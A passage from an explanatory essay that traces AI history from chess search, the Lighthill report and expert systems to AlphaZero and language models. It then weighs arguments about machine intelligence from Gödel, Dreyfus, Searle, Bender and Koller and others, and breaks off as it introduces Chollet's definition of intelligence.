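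Chess programs save time by skipping most of the positions. Suppose you have found a move that keeps the game level. You look at a second move, and the first reply you consider wins your queen for nothing. You can drop the second move without looking at the other replies, because it is already worse than the first. If a program always examined the best moves first, this trick would cut the number of positions from *b^d* to about 2*b*^(*d*/2), and the twelve-move search would take 18 seconds instead of 500 years. A program can't identify the best moves in advance, so it uses heuristics to guess, such as trying captures first.

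That kind of pruning is safe because it gives the same answer as a full search. A riskier heuristic discards moves that merely look bad. If a program keeps five of 35 moves at every turn, looking twelve moves ahead means searching only 244 million positions, which takes about a second. But the program will never find a winning sacrifice that it discarded at the first step.

### Lighthill's objection

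The most admired program of the early 1970s was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT. It held typed conversations about coloured blocks on a simulated table. It turned each sentence into a procedure and ran it against a complete description of the table. The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid already on the block or a block already in the box, and SHRDLU could tell which was meant by checking where things were.

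In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council sought an outsider's opinion of AI from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had worked on fluid flow. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), which also includes other scientists' responses to it. He found respectable work on automating particular jobs and on modelling the brain, but thought the attempt to build general-purpose intelligent programs was failing.

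Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. General methods for proving theorems or solving problems had all failed because of it. The programs that worked did so because their programmers had put in a great deal of knowledge about one kind of problem, which is what Lighthill meant by "heuristic". In chess, people had worked out what makes a position good, and the computer only added speed. "The intelligence contribution is human", he wrote. He thought Winograd's work was brilliant, but a large computer could barely manage a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the explosion to return if the program covered more subjects.

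McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that the field had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, that a heuristic was any device for reducing it, and that some heuristics were general. He also thought Lighthill had missed the main scientific problem, how to represent knowledge of the world in a program. But he conceded that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining what made it work, and that the inventors of general schemes such as GPS had promised too much.

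I think Lighthill was right about the programs of his day. The weak point in his argument was assuming that a heuristic has to come from a person. He knew about programs that learned, but thought they could not yet be applied to chess.

The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and their funders, and the effect lasted almost a decade. In the United States, DARPA also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, then fell sharply again when many of them disappointed. People now call these periods of low funding AI winters.

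### Rules written by hand

Expert systems turned Lighthill's complaint into a method. If only detailed knowledge worked, programmers would interview specialists and type the knowledge in.

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, chose antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis using about 500 if-then rules. Each rule carried a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion. In a trial published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use. McCarthy later pointed out that it would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline for cholera, although the patient might well die of the diarrhoea before the two weeks were up. A doctor would know of this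 danger, but MYCIN had no rule for it.

R1 was a commercial success that saved DEC a lot of money. Given a customer's order for a DEC computer, it added any missing parts and worked out how everything fitted together. It started with under a thousand rules and grew to several thousand. Staff had to keep rewriting the rules because DEC kept bringing out new products.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to fill in the common sense that such systems lacked. His team eventually entered millions of facts and rules in logical notation, such as that someone's mother is their female biological parent. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would soon contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading, but it never did. As American Heritage observes, the database also contained nothing about how people acquire such knowledge.

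### Systems that learn

In 1997, Deep Blue combined special chips for fast search with an evaluation of positions that IBM's engineers and chess masters had largely designed by hand. In checkers, the program Chinook relied even more on raw computation. By 1994 it had a table giving the outcome of all 443,748,401,247 positions with eight or fewer pieces, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote Chinook, concluded that a program could play superbly by search with very little knowledge of the game.

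This doesn't work for Go, where a player has around 250 possible moves each turn and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, used neural networks instead of a hand-written evaluation. One network, trained at first on human games, suggested which moves to consider, and another estimated who would win from a given position. Both networks were heuristics in the founders' sense, but they were learned through training rather than written by programmers.

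A year later, AlphaZero learned without human games. It began with the rules and random play, played against itself, and adjusted its network to predict the winner and the moves its search favored. Within a day of training it could beat the leading programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it won while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second as its opponent, because it was much better at choosing which ones to examine. This answers Lighthill's objection for board games, since the machine supplied the knowledge as well as the speed. However, AlphaZero needed exact rules, a clear winner, millions of practice games and a separate network for each game.

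GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and had learned to predict text. If you gave it a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, it could often continue the pattern with no further training. Its skill was very uneven. Brown and colleagues, who introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, report that when it had to answer without writing out any working, it got every two-digit addition right, about 80% of three-digit ones and about 9% of five-digit ones.

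Reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Through reinforcement learning, they learn to break problems up, check steps and abandon approaches that fail. They can also work as agents, using tools for hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and that METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it.

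The limits of these systems are harder to identify. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, points out that until about 2015 it was easy to name things that almost anyone could do and AI could not, such as recognising an object in a picture. Since then, many claims that AI could not do something have soon proved false. Lee's answer is that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In many jobs, people have to work out what needs doing, deal with colleagues, and change the goal halfway through.

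### Breadth

In the late 1990s Minsky complained that AI had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". This was fair at the time. The table shows how much the range of tasks a single system can do has grown since then.

| System | What one system could do | What a new task required |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, 1956 | Prove theorems in elementary logic | A new program |
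| GPS, 1957–67 | Eleven kinds of problem | A person to restate the problem in the program's terms |
| SHRDLU, 1971 | Talk about blocks on one table | New procedures for the new subject |
| MYCIN and R1, 1970s and 1980s | One specialist's decisions each | Hundreds or thousands of new rules |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Play chess | A new machine |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Play three board games, with a network for each | The rules and another round of training |
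| GPT-3, 2020 | Dozens of kinds of text task, many of them badly | A few examples |
| Agents, 2026 | Parts of almost any job done on a computer | Usually a description in ordinary language |

Any count of tasks is rough, because there is no agreed way to tell where one task ends and another begins. I would put more weight on the last column. For fifty years programmers had to do more work to make a system perform a new task, but now describing the task in a paragraph is often enough.

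Despite this breadth, GPT-3 was much worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator and much less reliable than R1 at configuring computers. Unlike the earlier systems, the models of 2026 are both broad and, in many fields, as good as specialists.

### The AI effect

People tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it, which is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. According to American Heritage, most people decided after Deep Blue's victory that it had only shown that chess could be reduced to a mass of calculation.

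Researchers often complain that this is unfair, but people were right about chess. A person who plays it well can usually learn other difficult things, and Deep Blue could not. The same has happened with language tests. By 2018, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks.

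It is unfair to dismiss a machine as unintelligent only because we know how it works. Any program that works has some mechanism, so by that standard no machine could ever be intelligent, and perhaps no brain could either once someone had explained it. The writer in American Scientist caught himself making this mistake about statistical translation, which matched words and phrases across millions of sentences without any grammar. He first thought the computer had missed the point, but then reflected that children also pick up grammar and meaning from the language around them, not from dictionaries.

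A better test of general ability is whether the method works on other tasks. Deep Blue's didn't, while AlphaZero's worked on other board games. A language model's method works on law, programming and chemistry, so "it only predicts words" is a much weaker objection to its general ability than "it only searches positions" was against Deep Blue. It may still be a good objection if "intelligence" means human-like thought or consciousness.

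### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models soon score close to 100% on individual benchmarks, and scores on the next test aren't comparable. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts different benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the statistics behind it. Each model has an ability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is one half. The values of *C*, *D* and *a* are those that best fit all the known scores together, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI requires at least four scores per model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks.

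The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. GPT-4 (March 2023) scored about 126. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another of its analyses dates the speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, so they may not fully explain it.

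In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter, The Epoch Brief, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The trend since the first reasoning model, 14 points a year, would have given about 167, so the score was roughly six months ahead. One high score could be partly luck, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found faster progress, using both unreleased and public models. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Outsiders can't easily check which reading is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

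The index covers only what its benchmarks test, so it leaves out physical skills and most of the untidy work that Lee describes. It also has no score that marks human-level performance. Because it combines results into a single number, two models with the same score may be good at quite different things. It measures how well a finished model performs, not how much experience the model needed, so it hardly bears on Chollet's definition of intelligence.

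### What drove the progress

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps for a while but then holds the programs back, until a general method that can use more computing power overtakes them. He named search and learning as the general methods, and his examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Cyc and AlphaZero fit the pattern very well.

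The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He said that human knowledge had moved into the design of the networks. For example, the networks that made image recognition work have a built-in assumption that a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture. People also choose the training data. Brooks had a point, though a general assumption like that takes far less work to supply than Cyc's millions of facts. The chess arithmetic above also shows that computing power is not enough by itself. A thousand times more computing power lets a plain search look two moves further ahead, so someone has to find a method that uses it better.

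Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 600,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet, the image recogniser that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10^23. That is about a fivefold increase every year for eight years.

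Training compute may have grown more slowly in recent years than people assumed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is at most 320 times as many as GPT-3 took six years earlier, or growth of at most about 2.6-fold a year.

The rest came from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that these cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. Algorithms then account for a little over half of the combined gain if computing power grows fivefold a year, and about two-thirds if it grows 2.6-fold. These shares are measured in logarithms because the two effects multiply. The estimate fits with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says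 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains.

These shares are less meaningful than they look, because the two causes depend on each other. One of the biggest improvements was the Transformer, the network design behind all the models discussed here, which replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that its advantage grows with the size of the model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient at a large one. Without big computers, nobody would have had much reason to adopt the Transformer.

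Reinforcement learning can also improve a model without any improvement in its basic training, where it learns to predict the next token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, tracks the average penalty for wrong predictions before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared this penalty with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and the Chinese news site IT之家 reports the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 both had a penalty of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction, at 0.876, but scored only 137. So nearly all the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came after basic training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after basic training too. Basic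 training has since started to improve quickly again.

### Reading the record forwards

The failure of earlier methods does not mean that today's must fail too, and anyone who predicts that progress will stop should be able to say what will stop it. GPS failed because of the combinatorial explosion, and expert systems failed because people had to write every rule. AlphaZero was limited to tasks with exact rules and a clear winner. Language models have largely escaped the first two problems. The third may still apply in a weaker form, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

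A steady trend also doesn't tell you which abilities will come next. Second Thoughts gives the example of someone in 2013 with a chart of speech-recognition scores. That person could have made a fair guess at the scores for 2015 but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

On Pachocki's measure, the penalty was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose only from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Here, too, no one could have predicted from the numbers that the first model would converse fluently or that the last would produce new mathematics. Pachocki expects more major abilities to appear at around 0.7, and says he doesn't know what they will be.

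## Arguments in principle about machine intelligence

A trend can continue for years before anyone can tell where it will end, so some people have tried to settle the matter by argument. They start from what a computer or a mind is and work out whether a computer could ever be a mind. The broadest arguments, if sound, would rule out any digital computer as a complete mind. Others rule out only one way of building AI. Some people accept everything a machine can do but deny that it amounts to intelligence.

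### Universal computation

The best-known argument that machines can be intelligent comes from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. He described a simple machine that can carry out any procedure written as a finite list of exact instructions. An ordinary computer with enough memory can do the same. So if the brain is a physical machine, and exact instructions can describe what it does, a computer can do it too.

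Muehlhauser quotes a 1961 panel discussion in which Claude Shannon accepted this argument with two provisos. The first was that a machine imitating another usually runs much more slowly than the original. The second, which he thought more important, was that someone has to describe the thing to be imitated exactly and in full detail. Nobody could do that for the brain in 1961, and nobody can now. The argument therefore shows that a thinking computer is possible, but it would only help an engineer who had such a description of the brain and did not mind how slowly the machine ran.

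Critics have objected to the case for machine intelligence on different grounds. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose denied that the mind is a computing machine. Hubert Dreyfus argued that much of what people do cannot be described exactly, and Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have argued that learning human behavior from examples would take too long.

Dreyfus also thought that researchers drew too much comfort from this argument. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he granted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a computer could in principle solve the equations for it. But that would simulate the brain's chemistry, much as a computer might simulate an aeroplane, whereas AI researchers wanted a program to reproduce thought by applying rules to facts about the world. Physics gives no reason to believe that rules and facts are enough to reproduce thought.

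He doubted that anyone could run the physical simulation either. He cited H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no computer can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits a second per gram of its mass, so a computer the size of the Earth could not have processed 10^93 bits in the planet's lifetime. This limit rules out examining every possible game of chess, since Shannon put the number of games at 10^120 or more. But it is hardly an obstacle to simulating a human brain, which has roughly 10^26 atoms, because a single gram of computer working at the limit could process about 10^21 bits a second for each atom.

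### The Gödel argument

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms with rules of proof) that can do simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, considers a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove the formula, it would have proved something false. So the system can't prove the formula, and the formula is therefore true.

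Lucas argued from this that no machine is an adequate model of the mind. He held that every machine embodies some formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a formula that it can't produce as true but that we can see is true.

The physicist Roger Penrose later applied the idea to the reasoner's own mind. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out the steps. Suppose some formal system captures all my powers of reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so the system must be sound, and it remains sound if I add the assumption that I am that system. I can then see that the enlarged system's Gödel formula is true, but the enlarged system can't prove it. So no formal system captures all my reasoning.

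Both versions credit people with knowledge that they don't have. Anyone can see that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true, but a machine can prove that conditional statement too. To know that the formula is true, you also need to know that the system is consistent. Nobody knows this about anything as complicated as human reasoning, and people often contradict themselves. An old example in the literature is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this is no evidence that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else.

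If the Lucas-Penrose argument worked, no computer could have all the cognitive abilities of a person (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*). It would still not rule out every artificial mind. Lucas allowed that people might one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own, and Penrose thinks the brain depends on physics that no computer can reproduce. The argument also has almost no bearing on what AI can do in practice, since no job requires proving one's own Gödel formula.

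### Dreyfus on know-how

Dreyfus's argument has held up much better. A philosopher, he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) after spending the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation. He compared AI researchers to alchemists and argued that people rely on know-how to tell what matters in a situation, and that nobody can reduce this know-how to explicit rules about separate facts. The programs of the time consisted of such rules and facts, so he concluded that they would fail wherever a task depended on noticing what was relevant.

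One of Dreyfus's examples was a chess player thinking aloud, who says he notices an undefended rook and only then starts to calculate. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so he could hardly have found the rook by checking everything on the board. Dreyfus thought the player was dimly aware of the whole position, and that this awareness drew his attention to the right area. A program had no such awareness, so it had to search.

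Betting on horses shows the difficulty outside a game with fixed rules. The horse's age, its jockey and its past results are usually enough to go on. But occasionally the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner, decides the race. A program that checked every fact that might be relevant would never finish, while one with a fixed list would sometimes miss the deciding fact. Adding rules about which facts to consider doesn't help much, because the program then needs further rules about when those apply.

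In the 1972 book, Dreyfus considered a better defence of rules, that they might describe a skill even if nobody follows them. For example, a cyclist stays upright by riding along a series of slight curves. A formula relates the sharpness of each curve to the speed, but no cyclist uses it. Dreyfus accepted that the formula describes what a successful rider achieves, but denied that such descriptions specify how a machine could achieve the same thing from moment to moment.

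Seymour Papert, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT with Minsky, answered the report at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none would. This objection is hard to answer logically. Dreyfus had shown that certain programs lacked something, and his examples made it plausible that more rules of the same kind wouldn't supply it, but he could not examine every possible program.

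Dreyfus also objected to how researchers measured progress. Two of them had defined it as any movement towards the ultimate goal, and he replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. Early success comes from the easy cases, and solving more of them doesn't bring researchers closer to the goal if the hard cases need a different method.

Comparing AI research to climbing a tree assumes that the hard cases need a different method, but the comparison can't show that they do. In 1965 Dreyfus had evidence that they did. He wrote that in the nine years since a chess program first beat a weak player, the only improvement was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board instead of a small one. Five government agencies had also spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable translator. Anyone who makes the same comparison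 about today's AI needs similar evidence that it has stopped improving.

Muehlhauser had expected to side with the AI researchers against Dreyfus, partly because he had low hopes for a critique by a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading Dreyfus's report, he decided that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He never published a detailed defence of this verdict, but the history of AI supports it. MYCIN's advice on cholera missed what mattered, and Cyc's staff spent decades entering common-sense knowledge without finishing. Dreyfus also noticed that programs without heuristics were doing at least as well as programs with them. A program by the logician Hao Wang that used no heuristics proved all the theorems set for the Logic Theorist in under five minutes, including the 14 that the Logic Theorist had failed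 to prove.

Dreyfus's careless wording made his argument look broader than it was. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed in the style of the time. In other places Dreyfus did mean the hardware. He predicted that everyday intelligence would require an entirely different sort of computer, and he was wrong, because neural networks run on digital chips.

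### Whether the critique applies to machines that learn

A programmer doesn't have to put know-how into words if a machine can learn it from examples. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)*, find that Dreyfus overlooked this possibility in his treatment of chess. He rightly dismissed searching every line of play, and he argued that masters could never put all their skill into rules of thumb, though he gave no general argument against a mathematical shortcut. But he did not consider that a computer might consult a record of masters' games. Deep Blue stored 700,000 grandmaster games. If a position had come up before, the program checked which moves strong players had chosen and how those games had ended, and sometimes it replied without any search. It was using know-how that the players had never explained. A language model does something similar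 with an enormous quantity of human writing, and AlphaZero learned which moves to examine without using human games.

Dreyfus later considered learning machines in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), written with his brother Stuart, an engineer. The brothers agreed that neural networks avoid the original objection, because a network can behave sensibly without containing a theory of its subject. But they saw another difficulty in how a network generalises. Given the examples 2, 4 and 8, someone who doubles each number will continue with 16, and someone who adds 2, then 4, then 6 will continue with 14. Both rules fit, and people get along because they mostly agree about which answer is natural. A designer can build that preference into a network for one task, but then the good sense is the designer's. The brothers suggested that to share this good sense in general, a network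 might need human desires and emotions and a body like ours.

Language models are strong evidence that a machine does not need a body, at least to work with words and symbols. They have no bodies or physical needs, yet they usually interpret a question as the person intended. This is probably because the people who wrote their training text had bodies and needs, and the text reflects much of their sense of what matters. The brothers' worry may still hold for skills that people rarely write about, such as handling unfamiliar objects.

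Philosophers still make the argument. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) applies Heidegger's ideas to current models, and attributes their confident falsehoods to imitating the connections in language without any stake in the world. On that view, more training should never fix the problem, a prediction that can be tested. In *What Can Computers Do Now*, Schuering and Schmid (2024) think that hybrid systems are coming closer to proving Dreyfus wrong. His original argument succeeded against one method, writing rules by hand. Extending it to learning machines means guessing what they will fail to learn, and so far they have learned far more than that guess would suggest.

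### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Van Rooij and her colleagues went further and offered a proof about Shannon's first proviso, the time needed, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024).

In one thought experiment, an engineer can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. She can draw as many flawless examples of human behaviour as she has time to read, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her job is to find a program, within a set length limit, that behaves as people do. The standard is very low, since the program only has to pick a human-like action noticeably more often than a random guess would.

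The theorem is that no method can do this in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the situation. If a situation takes *n* = 100 symbols to describe, a method that needs *n*^3 steps finishes in a million steps, but one that needs 2^*n* steps takes about 10^30. The proof shows that a fast method for the engineer's job would also give a fast method for a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, you get a supply of examples and have to say whether some short program predicts them perfectly or none does appreciably better than chance.

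The proof assumes that some problems have answers that are quick to check but that no fast method can find, even with the help of random choices. This is a standard conjecture in computer science, and few people would dispute it. The theorem's weakness is what it assumes about the examples.

Michael Guerzhoy made the main published objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The proof requires a learning method to work for every possible pattern of situations and actions that a short program could produce, including patterns that look like deliberate codes. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like". It would also have to account for how each learning method favours some patterns over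 others, which may be why the method succeeds.

The proof uses no fact about people, so its reasoning would apply equally if you replaced "situations" with photographs and "human-like actions" with correct labels. It would then show that no machine can efficiently learn to tell cats from dogs, which machines have done for over a decade. Planning the shortest route for a delivery van is also intractable in the worst case, but delivery companies routinely plan good routes.

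The theorem is probably correct as mathematics, but it doesn't support the conclusion about AI. A repaired version would count against learning from samples of human behaviour, not against machines in general. It would also have to account for reinforcement learning, where a system can find good actions that no person has demonstrated. Van Rooij and her colleagues accept that thinking may well be a form of computation.

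### Symbols and meaning

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a machine that behaved exactly like a person might still not understand anything. He imagined himself in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are perfect answers. He does everything that a computer running a program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, because programs only manipulate symbols by their shape, and that is not enough to grasp what the symbols mean, as minds do.

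The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But his head would then contain two sets of abilities, and asking the English speaker what he understands would tell us nothing about the other set. The image of a man with a book also misleads us about scale. A model the size of GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion arithmetic steps for each token, so at one step a second Searle would take about 11,000 years to produce a single short word, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about a process that long.

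The Chinese room argument sets no limit on what AI will do, because Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect. It concerns only whether the word "understanding" applies. Searle also accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine that does.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more testable claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), that a model trained only on form can't learn meaning. They defined form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They reasoned that a model trained only on form never encounters what speakers intend, so it can't learn how the two are related.

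Bender and Koller illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to say. When they put this emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied with nonsense.

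One reply, from Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), is that much of a word's meaning lies in its connections with other words. People blind from birth, for example, know that orange is closer to red than to blue, largely from what others have said. A learner with enough text could acquire many such connections, so the octopus would have a much better chance if it had tapped every cable in the world.

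Another reply is that the argument no longer describes how developers train the leading models. Bender and Koller granted that a system might learn meaning from data that included more than form. Current models train on pictures as well as text, and they write programs that a computer then runs, so the outcome depends on more than whether the words look right. The argument applies to training on form alone, and even there its practical prediction has done badly, since later chatbots trained mainly on text gave sensible advice about bears.

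### Goals and world models

Dreyfus and Bender both suspected that a machine could seem competent while having no grasp of the world. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem that limits this possibility. It shows that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on AI models that predict the results of an agent's actions, cites the theorem as showing that general agents need a world model.

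The proof works by giving the agent a choice between goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and you want to find out whether the agent's behaviour reflects this. You let it choose between two goals for the next hundred presses, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. If *k* is 50, a good agent picks "more than", and if *k* is 90 it picks "at most". A perfect agent changes its choice when *k* is about 70, so you can infer the probability from its choices. Even an agent that settles for half of the best available chance of success has to switch between about 68 and 72. By repeating this for every situation and action, you can reconstruct how the agent's surroundings work, and longer sequences make the reconstruction more accurate.

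The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can fully observe them, that the odds of each outcome never change, and that every situation can be reached from every other. Offices and kitchens don't meet these conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals, since they can succeed without a world model.

"Contain" slightly overstates the result. The agent's choices determine a model, much as a gambler's bets reveal what odds he believes in even if he has never written them down. Whether a network holds anything that looks like such a model is a separate question for people who examine its internals. Still, within its assumptions, the theorem rules out the popular view that a machine could reach long, varied goals about as well as possible while having only shortcuts that ignore how the world works. A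 sceptic has to argue that the machine's range is narrower than it looks, which experiments can test.

### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

Chen and his colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI had reached human-level intelligence, partly on the evidence that language models had passed the Turing test. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal, and in a longer version online, that this confuses performance with intelligence. They argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, and that general intelligence requires processes that support judgement, error correction and reliable performance on unfamiliar problems.

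One example given against judging intelligence by behaviour is a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could do this with pictures they had never seen, and no one thinks that this made them generally intelligent. But the example is weaker than it looks, because we know how limited pigeons are from all the other things they fail to do, which is also evidence from behaviour.

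Their comparison of how people and models judge news sources is more useful. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a firm answer, even if the material was explicitly described as uncertain. Marcus and his co-authors also cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate after researchers had removed essential information, which raises the suspicion that the models were not using that information to reach their answers.

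These studies date from 2025 and may not describe the models of late 2026, but they show how to go beyond comparing scores. The two sides could agree on tasks written after a model's training ended, and on a group of people to attempt them. Some versions would omit a crucial fact, and others would change the aim halfway through. If the model kept answering confidently where the people noticed that something was missing, Chen and his colleagues should give up the claim of human-level intelligence, at least for that kind of work. If the model detected missing information as often as the people did, and recovered from its mistakes as well as they did, Marcus and his co-authors would lose their evidence that it lacks judgement.

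Skeptics could still say that the model only approximates intelligence, but they would have to name a process that people have and the model lacks, and explain how an investigator could find it. Otherwise, the two sides would agree about everything the model does and differ only about what to call it, so no observation could settle the dispute.

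## Experiments on whether AI skills carry over to new problems

Since at least 2023, researchers have been running simpler versions of the test that Chen and Marcus need. They keep the structure of a problem, change its surface details or one of its rules, and see whether the model can still solve it.

In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 47 is 72. In base nine you carry at nine instead of ten, so the units, 5 and 7, make one nine with three left over. You write 3, carry 1 and get 73. The procedure is the same in both bases, so someone who understands it only needs to be told that the base has changed. A system that has only seen many ordinary sums will probably still answer 72.

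### Two measures of generality

Two well-known definitions try to make "general" exact. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), measure how well an agent achieves goals across all possible environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Υ is the intelligence of the agent π. Each μ is an environment that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent observations and rewards. Σ sums over all these environments. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and simpler environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

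Deep Blue would score very badly, since it could earn rewards in only one environment, chess, which takes far more than 20 bits to describe. Fast learners score somewhat higher, because an agent misses rewards while it is learning. But an agent that starts with all the answers stored does at least as well as one that works them out.

Chollet's definition corrects for that. His formula from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is, with some subscripts left out:

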